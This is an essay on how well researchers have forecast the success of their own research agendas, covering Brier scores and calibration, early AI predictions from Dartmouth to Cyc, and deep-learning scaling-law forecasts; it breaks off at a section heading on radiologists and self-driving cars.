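# How reliably researchers have judged the promise of their own research agendas

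## What a researcher's forecast of their own work claims, and how it is scored

In *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958), Simon and Newell forecast that a digital computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years, but it took nearly forty. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965), Moore forecast that the most economical chip would carry about 65,000 components by 1975, and the industry reached that number on time.

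All three men were forecasting their own work. Herbert Simon and Allen Newell had helped to write one of the earliest artificial intelligence programs, which found proofs of mathematical theorems. Gordon Moore ran the research laboratory at Fairchild Semiconductor, which made the chips. Researchers routinely make such forecasts in grant proposals, interviews and company plans, and funders, governments and students choosing a field act on them. Usually nobody knows the approach better or has more to gain from its looking good. Evidence on how far to trust these forecasts comes from histories of particular fields, tallies of published promises, surveys that collected probabilities and later checked them against outcomes, and experiments.

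An *agenda* is a sustained line of research built on one technical approach to a stated goal, such as using silicon circuits to make electronics cheap. An *agenda-holder* is a person or team that founded or leads an agenda and whose standing or income depends on it. A *self-forecast* is an agenda-holder's statement of whether, when or how well their own agenda, rather than a rival's, will succeed.

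### Four claims that sound like one

An agenda-holder who says "this will work" may be claiming any of the following:

- Feasibility: the approach can reach the goal at all.
- Timing: it will reach the goal by a certain date.
- Value: reaching the goal will matter.
- Advantage: the approach will do better than the alternatives.

At least one large funder, the US defence research agency DARPA, asks about these separately. DARPA's *The Heilmeier Catechism* lists eight questions that George Heilmeier, a former director of the agency, wrote for people proposing projects. He asked them why they think a new approach will succeed, how long it will take, what difference success would make, and how people do the job today and with what limits.

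Simon and Newell's chess forecast was right about feasibility but thirty years too early on timing. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, on vastly more powerful computers than theirs, as the economics blog Conversable Economist notes in *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020). The advantage of their agenda over others is harder to judge, because the forecast named only "a digital computer", so a machine from any school of programming would have satisfied it. Deep Blue fell short of the value they forecast, since it only played chess and the same speech predicted machines that could handle the whole range of problems open to the human mind.

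The probability of success by a given date can't exceed the probability of success at any time, so a researcher who gives 60% to success by 2035 must give at least 60% to eventual success. A claim that an agenda is feasible, with no date attached, is very hard to refute because the researcher can always ask for more time. A researcher under pressure can retreat from "by 2035" to "eventually" without appearing to change their mind.

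### Conditions, reference classes and base rates

A *conditional forecast* applies only if a stated condition is met, such as a level of funding. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, treat every research plan as a conditional forecast that whoever carries out the plan will reach its goal. One of their cases is the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which gave artificial intelligence its name. The organisers expected a significant advance on at least one of several problems if a carefully selected group worked together for a summer.

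That forecast can be scored because the summer took place. Many other forecasts depend on conditions that are never met. Suppose a researcher promises success for $100 million and receives $20 million. If the project then fails, the promise is still untested, and the researcher can go on believing it. Listeners who forget the condition will overestimate the chance of success. Suppose a researcher gives a 70% chance of success with full funding and 10% without it, and full funding has a 30% chance of arriving. People will later repeat the 70% figure, although the overall chance of success is 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.1, or 28%.

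A *reference class* is a set of past projects similar enough to compare with the present one, and a *base rate* is the share of those projects that succeeded. If 12 of 60 comparable projects reached their goal, the base rate is 20%, and a researcher who gives a new project an 80% chance of success should explain what makes it different.

Deciding which projects are comparable is difficult. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that the Dartmouth organisers implicitly used their own earlier successes, in which they had solved hard problems by building simple models and then richer ones, and that the new problems looked similar. A commenter on *AI prediction case study 1*, a web version of that analysis, instead proposed ambitious scientific and industrial projects, such as the failed Fifth Generation computer project. The commenter excluded the Moon landing, arguing that it took enormous scaling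 up rather than the solution of unknown problems. Armstrong and colleagues similarly distinguish goals that need "grind", meaning hard work and resources, from goals that need insight, and they think people can predict grind quite well.

Moore thought his own forecast depended mainly on sustained work. To raise the share of working chips, he wrote, "Only the engineering effort is needed." He was also extending a trend of yearly doubling, though it rested on very few data points. The distinction between problems that mainly need sustained work and those that need more than that probably explains part of the difference between the chip forecast and the chess forecast. It is less useful in advance, because the researcher who calls a problem "just engineering" is often the one whose agenda is being judged.

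### Scoring the probabilities

Once researchers state probabilities for their own projects, their forecasts can be scored on calibration and discrimination. *Calibration* is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen, so about 70% of the projects given a 70% chance should succeed. *Discrimination* is the ability to give higher probabilities to projects that succeed than to those that fail. Meteorologists developed most of this vocabulary. According to the WMO's *WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research*, forecasts can discriminate well between events even when the forecast values are wrong.

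The *Brier score* is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here n is the number of forecasts, pᵢ is a stated probability and yᵢ is the outcome. A lower score is better. The score is named after Brier, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, who proposed it for rain forecasts in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). He added the squared gap for "rain" to the squared gap for "no rain", so his scale runs from 0 to 2. The version now commonly used for yes-or-no events runs from 0 to 1.

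Take five invented projects, each with a different holder.

| Project | Holder's probability | Outcome | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | Success (1) | 0.0025 |
| B | 90% | Success (1) | 0.0100 |
| C | 80% | Failure (0) | 0.6400 |
| D | 70% | Failure (0) | 0.4900 |
| E | 60% | Failure (0) | 0.3600 |

The squared gaps add up to 1.5025, and dividing by five gives a Brier score of 0.30. Someone who said 50% every time would have scored 0.25 whatever the outcomes, because every gap would be 0.5. Two of the five projects succeeded, so someone who gave each project that base rate of 40% would have scored 0.24. By this measure, the holders did worse than someone who knew nothing about the individual projects.

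The forecasts still rank the projects perfectly, because in all six possible pairings of a success with a failure, the success had the higher probability. Statisticians call the share of pairs ranked correctly the area under the curve, or AUC, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is what guessing would give. Benjamin, Hey and colleagues (2022), in *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials*, used both AUC and the Brier score to assess researchers' forecasts for their own trials. The forecasts in the example were too high, averaging 79% when 40% of the projects succeeded. Subtracting 40 points from each gives 55, 50, 40, 30 and 20%, and lowers the Brier score to 0.15, well ahead of both benchmarks. A funder who believed the original forecasts would have expected about four successes instead of two, but those forecasts were still the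 best available guide to which projects would succeed.

Both the correction and the 40% base rate use the outcomes, which a forecaster doesn't yet have. Brier pointed out in 1950 that a forecaster does not know in advance how often it will rain and has to estimate it from past climate. For research agendas, the estimate has to come from a reference class, and the choice of class is open to argument.

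*On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (Hoessly, 2025) shows that a forecaster gets the best expected Brier score by stating the true probability, and that an error adds its square to the expected score. Overstating by 10 percentage points therefore worsens the score by 0.01 on average, and overstating by 40 points worsens it by 0.16. Brier wrote that a forecaster who puts down only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them "is fooling nobody but himself". That holds when only the score matters, but a researcher who wins a grant by overstating their chances by 10 points has barely worsened their expected score.

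Hoessly also warns that a low score does not prove good calibration, and that scores from fields with different success rates are not comparable. In a field where one project in twenty succeeds, a person who says 5% every time scores about 0.05 without being able to tell which projects are more likely to succeed. Scores also vary by chance. Hoessly simulated 300 events with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. A forecaster who knew all the probabilities typically scored 0.167, but chance alone moved the score between 0.144 and 0.190 in 95% of runs. Five projects are enough to show how the score is calculated, but far too few to judge a forecaster by.

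Three more terms describe recurring errors. *Optimism bias* is a systematic tendency for forecasts to be more favourable than outcomes. The gap between 79% and 40% above would be an example if it recurred across many sets of projects. The *planning fallacy* is the tendency to underestimate how long one's own project will take, even when one knows that similar projects ran late. The *winner's curse* is the tendency for options chosen for their high estimates to turn out worse than estimated, which can happen even if no individual forecaster is biased.

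### Why the historical record misleads

The surviving self-forecasts are not a random sample. People retell a spectacular failure for decades, but they are less likely to repeat a cautious forecast from 1960 that turned out about right. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for evidence about forecasts ten or more years ahead for a grantmaker, and found that most arguments on the subject consisted of examples picked to suit the conclusion. Contrasting Simon and Newell with Moore relies on the same kind of examples, so it can't show how often such forecasts fail or succeed.

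Famous failures make researchers look like worse judges of their own agendas than they were, but forgotten failures have the opposite effect. A team that drops an approach after three years rarely publishes a final probability for it. A historian who starts from today's technologies will find their founders' early confidence but miss the equal confidence of people whose approach left no product. There is no good way to measure either effect or their combined effect.

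Some people are also more likely than others to publish their forecasts. In a 1958 *Letter to the Editor* replying to Simon and Newell, the mathematician Richard Bellman advised anyone who wanted honour as a prophet never to make negative predictions, a rule he called the "Principle of Optimism". The research group AI Impacts describes a similar bias in *Publication biases toward shorter predictions*. If ten people write books about the year 2050, those who expect human-level AI before then will mention it, while those who expect it later may have no reason to. AI Impacts estimates that the resulting gap between public statements and surveys is less than a decade. The group also argues, in *Selection bias from optimistic experts*, that people who join a field may already differ from outsiders. Researchers working on general AI gave dates about two decades earlier than other AI researchers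 did, though AI Impacts concedes that greater expertise could also explain the difference. These forecasts concern a whole field, so they make such selection plausible for single agendas but don't measure its size.

A public statement may not reflect what the speaker expects. The WMO group, following the meteorologist Allan Murphy, separates a forecast's consistency (whether it matches the forecaster's own best judgement) from its quality (whether it matches what happened). Researchers use grant proposals and investor presentations to raise money, so they have reason to depart from their best judgement. According to the Computer History Museum, Moore's article began as an internal document meant to encourage Fairchild's customers to adopt the newest chips, and its prediction became a self-fulfilling prophecy that guided executives across the industry. The prediction's success is therefore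 evidence partly of foresight and partly of coordination. When a public promise fails, the researcher who made it may have privately expected less. A funder can ignore this difference when deciding how much to discount a promise, but it matters to anyone trying to explain why the promise was wrong.

Many statements are too vague to score. Muehlhauser contrasts a 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000, which anyone can check, with a 1964 forecast that "reliable" weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988. Simon and Newell's chess forecast could be checked, but they also predicted computer music that critics would credit with "considerable aesthetic value", which critics could dispute indefinitely. Vague forecasts are also easier to misremember. Armstrong and colleagues note that people misremember themselves as having been right, so they advise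 judging a forecast only by what its author wrote at the time.

Many recent forecasts have not come due, and the ones that resolve early are a skewed sample. A forecast of success by 2040 can come true in 2030 but cannot fail until 2040, so a count made in 2030 of resolved forecasts will include the early successes and none of the failures. Short projects can have the same problem. When Benjamin and colleagues did their analysis, they had main results for only 104 of their 740 trials.

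Each kind of evidence avoids some of these problems. A case history can show what researchers claimed for their agenda, on what grounds, and whether they were wrong about feasibility, timing, value or advantage, but it cannot supply a rate, because somebody chose the case. A count of published promises can supply a rate if the person counting fixes the rule for inclusion before looking at the outcomes. However, promises seldom carry probabilities, and a tally of missed dates cannot separate promises made with 55% confidence from those made with 95%. Probabilities that researchers state in advance and somebody scores later measure calibration and discrimination directly, but they rely on volunteers and on projects short enough to finish. Finding out what causes the errors requires experiments in which people forecast under conditions that the experimenter varies; Muehlhauser found very few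 studies of past forecasts that could separate one cause from another. Experiments on the planning fallacy can separate causes, but most use tasks that last days or weeks and people whose careers do not depend on the outcome.

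## Artificial intelligence from 1956 to the 1990s

The founders of artificial intelligence wrote down their forecasts, usually with a date and often with reasons. Their original wording matters because later retellings have made several of the forecasts sound bolder than they were.

### The Dartmouth summer

McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues asked for ten people and two months in *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (31 August 1955). They started from the conjecture that people could in principle describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. They promised an advance by the end of the summer in at least one of four abilities: using language, forming concepts, solving problems then reserved for humans, and self-improvement.

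The technical reason for confidence in the 1955 Dartmouth proposal was that the hardware seemed nearly good enough. The proposal acknowledged that existing computers might be too slow and small to simulate many of the brain's higher functions, but said that "the major obstacle is not lack of machine capacity" but the inability to write programs that made full use of the machines. Ten capable researchers might well make progress on a programming problem in a summer.

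Fifty years later, in *The Dartmouth Workshop*, McCarthy explained why the workshop hadn't produced the breakthrough towards human-level AI he had hoped for. The Rockefeller Foundation gave half the money requested. More importantly, the participants had research agendas of their own and "weren't much deflected from them", so they came at different times and for different lengths of time. Newell and Simon stayed only a few days, but McCarthy calls them the stars of the show because they brought a program that proved theorems in logic. The forecast had depended on a selected group working together for a summer, which only partly happened. But that explains little of the failure, since much larger groups worked on the same problems for decades without solving them.

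Armstrong and colleagues asked how the proposal would have looked to a neutral reader in 1955 and reached a surprisingly favourable answer. The organisers included the designer of a commercial computer and the founder of information theory, so they had direct experience of what computers could do. They had broken the problem into parts, knew that exhaustive search was inefficient, and suggested starting with simple models. Computers were already doing mathematics that had previously required highly skilled people, and there was no obvious reason to expect parsing English to be much harder. A blogger describes a similar change of mind in *In the beginning, Dartmouth created the AI and the hype*, having known the proposal only for its "absurd optimism" before reading it in full.

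Armstrong and colleagues also list doubts a reader could have raised at the time. Philosophers had long pointed out how complicated the mind is. The early successes might have been the easy ones. The IBM 701, a leading computer of the day, had about 9 kilobytes of memory, so anyone who expected intelligence from such a machine was assuming that most of the brain's processing was wasted. Armstrong and colleagues thought the plan would have seemed ideal if the organisers had admitted that some parts might turn out to be hard.

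Armstrong and colleagues conclude that the forecast was reasonable on the evidence of its day but also very wrong. They think the organisers confused understanding a concept informally, and capturing some of it in a formal model, with being able to capture all of it. "Very wrong" seems a little harsh, since the proposal promised an advance on one or more tasks and they fault it for not finishing them. The verdict is also dated. In 2014 they could write that nobody had completed any of the tasks, but by 2026 computers use language fluently and have proved a conjecture that mathematicians had been unable to prove since 1859. Computers do both mainly with neural networks, one of the seven topics the proposal listed. The organisers now look largely right that the tasks were feasible, though decades too optimistic about the timing.

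A commenter on *AI prediction case study 1* suggests the cause was more mundane, since planners often fit their estimates to the available deadline and budget instead of adding up the work. Ten people for two months does look more like something a foundation might fund than an estimate of the work that language or abstraction would require.

### Four predictions for 1967

On 14 November 1957, Simon gave the talk that he and Newell had written, so their ten-year deadline was November 1967. He admitted that successful examples were "still very few". The examples in the extracts that Conversable Economist reprints include a program that learned to tell the letter O from the letter A, a computer that designed small electric motors, another that played fair checkers, and the University of Illinois's ILLIAC computer, which composed music.

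The strongest example was their own program, the Logic Theorist. In *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving*, Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958) reported giving it the first 52 theorems from a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, a classic of symbolic logic. It proved 38, about half of those in less than a minute each. The program used *heuristics*, rules of thumb for choosing promising steps. The researchers calculated that the main exhaustive method they compared it with would need hundreds or even thousands of years to find proofs that the program found in minutes. They also wrote in 1958 that "only moderate extrapolation" from existing programs would give the power needed to fulfil the theorem and music predictions.

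| Prediction | Position in November 1967 | Best later candidate | How late | Founders' method? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World chess champion | Programs played weak amateur chess | Deep Blue beats Kasparov, 1997 | About 30 years | Mostly not |
| Important new theorem | None | Riemann hypothesis, 2026 | 59 years | No |
| Music that critics value | No general acceptance | No agreed event | Unknown | Unclear |
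| Most psychological theories take the form of programs | A small minority | Partial, from the late 1970s | Ten years or more | Yes |

*Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965), a philosopher's hostile review of the field, reports that a ten-year-old novice beat Newell, Shaw and Simon's chess program in 35 moves in October 1960. By 1967 an MIT program was entering amateur tournaments, but it still played far below champion level.

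Simon and Newell's chess prediction was most naturally fulfilled in 1997, when Deep Blue beat Kasparov, although no title was at stake. Crocker (1997), in *Re: Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions*, objected that IBM had tuned the machine to beat Kasparov and that it would probably have failed in the qualifying rounds of a real championship. But Simon and Newell had allowed for rules that barred computers, so their prediction was really about playing strength, and Kasparov was widely recognised as the best human player. Accepting Crocker's objection would move the date by only a few years, because programs soon surpassed every human player. *A Prediction Ahead of its Time* reports Simon's remark that he had been off by a factor of four. He was also disappointed that Deep Blue won mainly by examining enormous numbers of positions on special hardware, because he had wanted programs that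 chose moves as people do.

In 1959 a program by Herbert Gelernter at IBM rediscovered a short proof that the base angles of an isosceles triangle are equal. One reviewer wrote that the greatest mathematicians of 2,000 years had missed the proof, but Dreyfus traced it back to Pappus, around AD 300.

The four-colour theorem, proved in 1976, says that four colours are enough for any flat map. The result was new and important, but Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken devised the argument and used a computer to check a very large number of cases, so it's hard to say that the computer discovered anything. In 1996 a program at Argonne National Laboratory proved the Robbins conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since the 1930s. It is much easier to credit that program with a discovery, but few mathematicians would consider the result major.

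The AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 removes the doubt about importance. The hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, dates from 1859, and Armstrong and colleagues had used it as their example of a problem that needs insight and whose solution nobody can date in advance. The mathematician Levent Alpöge guided the approach taken by Claude, Anthropic's AI system, until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Alpöge released the proof on 20 November in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day, as they report in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). It therefore seems fair to count the prediction as fulfilled by 2026 at the latest. A very strict reader could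 object that a human thought of the statement, but Newell and Simon spoke of their own program "discovering" proofs of theorems that came from a book. Claude is a neural network trained on large amounts of data, which is very different from a set of hand-written heuristics.

**Music.** Simon had heard from "a competent judge" that ILLIAC's music was aesthetically interesting, so he may have thought his music prediction had nearly come true. In the 1990s some listeners mistook pieces by David Cope's composing program for real Bach, but the prediction was about critics, and it is too vague to tell when, if ever, it came true. *General AI and the principle of optimism* (2019), a post on the blog Acquisition Talk, counted only the chess prediction as having come true and remarked that hardly anyone seemed to listen to computer music.

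**Psychology.** Simon and Newell expected most psychological theories to become computer programs or "qualitative statements about the characteristics of computer programs". Gigerenzer and Goldstein, in *Herbert Simon on mind as computer*, checked the annual reports of Harvard's Center for Cognitive Studies, a likely early adopter, and found that it was still running no cognitive simulations in 1969. Its computer was in use for 83 hours in an average week, 56 of them for debugging and maintenance. Even in Simon's own department, most of the younger psychologists he tried to recruit stayed away. Ideas from computing spread through the study of thinking from the late 1970s, once psychologists had personal computers. A generous judge could count the many theories that describe thought as information processing, but "most theories in psychology" would still be too strong. This is the only one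 of the four predictions that the founders' own approach did much to fulfil.

None of Newell and Simon's four predictions came true on time. They gave no probabilities, but if they had put only 60% on each, their Brier score would have been 0.36, worse than the 0.25 they would have got by saying 50% every time. Simon still called the predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" in an email exchange, *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (Rapaport and Simon, 1998), and said that he would make them again. They hold up well as claims about what computers could eventually do, but he and Newell had put "within ten years" in front of every one.

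### Minsky in 1967 and 1970

Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, traced many early forecasts to their sources. In 1961 Minsky said that machines "may surpass us in general intelligence" within his listeners' lifetime. In 1967 he went further, writing that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm" and that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved. He cited machines that played games, learned to play them, and handled abstract mathematics and ordinary-language expressions. If a generation is thirty years, his forecast was for 1997, when computers could beat Kasparov at chess but could do very little of what a child can do. Minsky had taken separate demonstrations as a sign that the general problem was close to being solved.

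Minsky may never have made his most famous forecast. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted him as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being would exist in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it and wrote a long rebuttal. The article is unreliable in any case, since its author called Alan Turing "Ronald" and said that a robot that could barely manage straight corridors could explore the Moon. Minsky later said that at the time he had shared McCarthy's view that an intelligent system would take between four and four hundred years. But Muehlhauser found no source for Minsky saying so before 1981, so his recollection isn't conclusive. The 1967 statement is the one to score because it is in his own published words.

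### Perceptrons and machine translation

Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at Cornell, worked on learning machines modelled loosely on nerve cells. His *perceptron* added up its inputs, each multiplied by a weight, and switched on if the total passed a threshold. A simple rule adjusted the weights after a mistake. In July 1958 he and the US Navy, which paid for the work, showed reporters a simulated version that had learned to tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right. *The New York Times* reported that the Navy expected the machine would eventually walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious, and that later perceptrons would recognise people and translate speech instantly. It's unclear how much of this was Rosenblatt's own wording.

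Rosenblatt did have a solid technical reason for confidence. If any set of weights can separate two groups of examples, the learning rule will find one in a finite number of steps. But for some tasks no such weights exist. Suppose a perceptron with two inputs should switch on when exactly one input is on. Each weight alone must then exceed the threshold, and the threshold can't be below zero, because the perceptron must stay off when both inputs are off. But then the two weights together also exceed the threshold, so the perceptron wrongly switches on when both inputs are on, however long it is trained. In 1969 Minsky and Seymour Papert published a book of negative results about simple networks of this kind, and funding soon fell to almost nothing. Rosenblatt had been far too optimistic about what a single layer could do, although networks with many layers later succeeded at most of the tasks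 on the list.

Machine translation followed a similar course. In January 1954 IBM and Georgetown University showed a computer translating more than sixty Russian sentences, using 250 words and six rules of grammar. Léon Dostert, who led the Georgetown side, said that machine translation in important areas of several languages might be a reality within five years, perhaps three. Programmers could already build an automatic dictionary, and handling grammar seemed to require only more rules.

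By Dreyfus's figures, five US government agencies spent about $16 million on machine translation over the following decade. In 1966 the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), which the government had set up to review the work, reported that there had been no machine translation of general scientific text and that "none is in immediate prospect". The government then cancelled its funding for translation projects. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who had worked on machine translation himself, had already explained that translation requires facts that dictionaries and grammars don't contain. For example, translating "the box was in the pen" requires knowing that a box fits inside a child's playpen but not inside a writing pen.

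### Two projects of the 1980s

By 1980 most AI researchers had given up forecasting general intelligence and were building *expert systems*, programs that applied the rules specialists used in one narrow area. Some made money, and one that configured computer orders was saving the Digital Equipment Corporation an estimated $40 million a year by 1986.

Japan announced its Fifth Generation project in 1981 as a ten-year plan for computers that would reason from stored knowledge and converse in ordinary language. The planners argued that a computer could do such reasoning as a long series of logical inferences, divided among many processors. The project ended in 1992 with working parallel machines and software, but it had not produced computers that could converse as planned, and it attracted little commercial interest. The engineers met much of their hardware plan but were wrong about what the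 hardware would make possible. Ordinary computers had improved so quickly that special machines for logic offered little advantage, and faster inference did not supply the knowledge that the programs lacked.

In 1984 Douglas Lenat started Cyc at a research consortium that American companies had formed in response to Japan's Fifth Generation computer project. He thought that expert systems failed outside their specialities because they lacked common sense, and that people could type common sense in as logical statements until the program knew enough to learn by reading. In 1986 he estimated that this would take about 250,000 rules and 350 person-years. By 2017 Cyc held some 24.5 million rules and assertions and had taken well over 1,000 person-years. The two counts may not cover quite the same things, but he seems to have underestimated the size of the knowledge by a factor of about 100 and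 the labour by a factor of at least three. Companies found uses for Cyc, but it never came to learn mainly by reading.

### From small problems to large ones

Most of the earlier forecasts rest on the assumption that a program able to solve small problems of a certain kind quickly will solve large ones, given more work and better machines. This holds only if the difficulty does not grow much faster than the available effort.

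For problems that a program solves by searching, it does grow faster. Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, had already published the relevant figures. A player has about 30 legal moves in a typical position, so one move by each side gives 30 × 30, or roughly 1,000, possibilities. Looking n moves ahead for both sides therefore means examining about 1,000ⁿ lines of play. A computer that examines a million lines a second needs:

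- one second for two moves ahead
- 17 minutes for three
- 12 days for four
- 32 years for five

A machine a thousand times faster can search only one move further ahead. At Dartmouth, McCarthy suggested skipping lines of play that cannot affect the choice of move, a method now known as alpha-beta pruning. At best, it lets the same machine look about twice as far ahead, but the number of positions to search still grows exponentially with depth.

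The Logic Theorist's results contained the same warning. Newell and colleagues noted that solution times rose sharply, "perhaps exponentially", with each extra step in a proof. With all the earlier theorems in memory, the program proved one theorem in a single step, which took about ten seconds. With only one earlier theorem in memory, it needed three steps and fifteen minutes, 90 times as long, and with none it failed. If every further step had multiplied the time at the same rate, a ten-step proof would have taken about two centuries. Two measurements can't establish a rate, but they were a reason to hesitate before extrapolating.

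The founders knew that exhaustive search was hopeless and hoped that heuristics would make it unnecessary, but the 52 theorems were too easy to test whether they could. As Dreyfus points out, the logician Hao Wang soon wrote a program that proved all 52 in under five minutes without using heuristics.

Gelernter made the same inference on a smaller scale. After his program's success in geometry, he wrote in 1960 that hardly any expert would deny that "machines will be proving interesting theorems in number theory three years hence". No machine had done so by 1963. Bar-Hillel wrote of the early successes in machine translation that the problems solved "were indeed many but just the simplest ones". By 1982 *Fortune* magazine was calling this inference the "first-step fallacy", and Patrick Winston of MIT told its reporter that he feared another round of romantic expectations.

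Extrapolating from a small success is not always a mistake. Moore did it with several years of rising component counts to go on, so he had already seen what happened as chips became more complex. Simon and Newell had results for easy problems but hardly any for harder ones. Cyc and the Fifth Generation project fit this pattern less well, because their planners had seen small programs fail to scale up and thought they had found what was missing.

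### What the famous cases leave out

Some of these forecasts were less bold than their reputation suggests. In 1960 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do", which writers still quote as a forecast of human-level AI. Muehlhauser points out that in the same passage Simon expected people to keep their advantage in some manual work, some problem solving and face-to-face services.

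Other leading researchers were more careful and are seldom quoted for it. Shannon, who had signed the Dartmouth proposal, wrote in 1963 that he did not expect spectacular results from neural networks within a decade or two unless there was a breakthrough in the study of the brain, and he was right. In 1960 the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider cited an Air Force study group's estimate that machines would do little militarily significant thinking alone before 1980. He wrote that this left about fifteen years for people and computers to work as partners, but that the fifteen "may be 10 or 500". Most early papers made no such forecast. In a 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists working in or near the field, 27% expected human-level machines within 20 years, while 42% correctly expected them to take more than 50.

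The cases are also not independent. Minsky helped write the Dartmouth proposal, made the 1967 forecast and co-wrote the book that damaged Rosenblatt's agenda. Gelernter's geometry program grew out of an idea that Minsky presented at Dartmouth and Rochester took back to IBM. Newell and Simon also attended the workshop. Several of the best-known failures therefore come from a few colleagues who shared assumptions and had seen the same demonstrations, so they are weak evidence of how often founders of research agendas in general expect too much.

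## Deep learning and the forecasts of AI company leaders

Neural networks are the usual counterexample to the view that researchers always expect too much of their own approach. Most computer scientists gave up on Rosenblatt's perceptron and similar models around 1970, and many gave up on neural networks again in the 1990s, but a few researchers kept working on them. Three of these researchers, Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, won the 2018 Turing Award for work that nearly all of today's AI builds on. Hinton and the leaders of several AI companies have since forecast what would happen by particular dates, some of which have passed.

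### Persistence without dates

Before 2012 the three researchers mostly argued that their approach could work and had advantages over others, and none of them made a well-known prediction about when it would succeed. In a 2007 book chapter, for example, Bengio and LeCun argued, correctly but without giving a date, that networks with many layers could learn complicated tasks such as vision, for which the popular methods of the day would need an impractical number of examples.

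In March 1995 Vladimir Vapnik, who had helped invent a rival method called support vector machines, bet his Bell Labs colleague Larry Jackel a fancy dinner that by March 2005 no one "in his right mind" would use neural networks essentially like those of 1995. LeCun signed as a witness. Vapnik lost, because people were still using such networks, including LeCun's. Jackel, who supported neural networks and ran the department where LeCun worked, also lost a dinner. He had bet that by 2000 people would understand in quantitative terms why large networks worked as well as they did, and they did not.

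The turning point came in 2012, in a competition to label photographs with one of 1,000 categories. A network built by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton left the right label out of its top five guesses 15.3% of the time, against 26.2% for the best rival. The training method was somewhat different from the one Hinton had expected to succeed. In 2006 he and his colleagues had trained deep networks one layer at a time on unlabelled data, and for several years many in the group thought this was the key to making deep networks work. The 2012 network skipped that step and relied on over a million labelled photographs and two graphics processors. Hinton later said that earlier labelled datasets had been thousands of times too small and computers millions of times too slow. If so, predicting in 1990 when deep networks would succeed would have mainly required predicting how fast chips and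 datasets would grow.

Nobody can calculate a Brier score for the three on this. Persistence is weak evidence of how likely a researcher thinks success is, since it can be sensible to spend a career on an approach with a 10% chance of working if success would matter enormously and few others are trying. Lenat worked on Cyc for almost four decades with much the same resolve. In 2005, it would have been hard to tell from the founders' confidence alone whether deep learning or Cyc would succeed.

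### The scaling forecasts

The next generation of neural network researchers did make forecasts in numbers. A language model's *loss* measures how badly it predicts the next piece of text, so lower is better. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan, Dario Amodei and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, trained models of many sizes and found that loss fell along a smooth curve as they added computing power, data or parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). For computing power C, used as efficiently as possible, the curve was roughly

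L(C) = (C₀/C)^0.05

where C₀ is a constant. Ten times the computing power multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or 0.89, which is an 11% reduction. Halving the loss takes 2^20, or about a million, times as much.

Kaplan and colleagues expected this trend to continue in much larger models. They also predicted that the best way to use ten times the computing power would be to make the model about 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times as much data. They calculated that their curves would give contradictory predictions at around a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens (words or parts of words), so the trend had to break down by that point.

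The main forecast was largely accurate. Four months later OpenAI published GPT-3, whose loss stayed close to the predicted curve as computing power increased another hundredfold. In 2023 the company reported that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of the computing power, and had recorded the prediction shortly after the training run began. The advice on how to allocate computing power was wrong. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind found that model size and data should grow at about the same rate. A model with 70 billion parameters trained that way outperformed a 280-billion-parameter model trained with the same computing power.

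Later researchers also had to add a constant to the formula to represent the loss that no amount of scaling removes, as *Scaling Laws for Linear Complexity Language Models* (2024) describes. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) finds that the standard formula combining model size and data often fits significantly worse than other methods. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats such curves as local empirical models because their slopes differ between experiments. Like Moore in 1965, the scaling-law researchers extended a measured trend without a settled theory of why it held, though they had far more data points than he did.

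Forecasting a model's loss is different from forecasting what it will be able to do. OpenAI also predicted GPT-4's success rate on a set of simple programming problems, but said some abilities remained hard to predict. Dario Amodei, who left OpenAI to co-found Anthropic, recalled in the Council on Foreign Relations' event *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* that his group had gone much further around 2019. When models cost $1,000 to $10,000 to train, they forecast that the trends would hold up to $10 billion, and that within five years models would earn billions of dollars and help people write code. All of that happened. However, he was describing these forecasts years later, so Armstrong and colleagues' warning about misremembered predictions applies to him too. In a later interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Amodei said that progress had matched his expectations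 to within a year or two, but that he might not have predicted "the specific direction of code".

### Radiologists and self-driving cars

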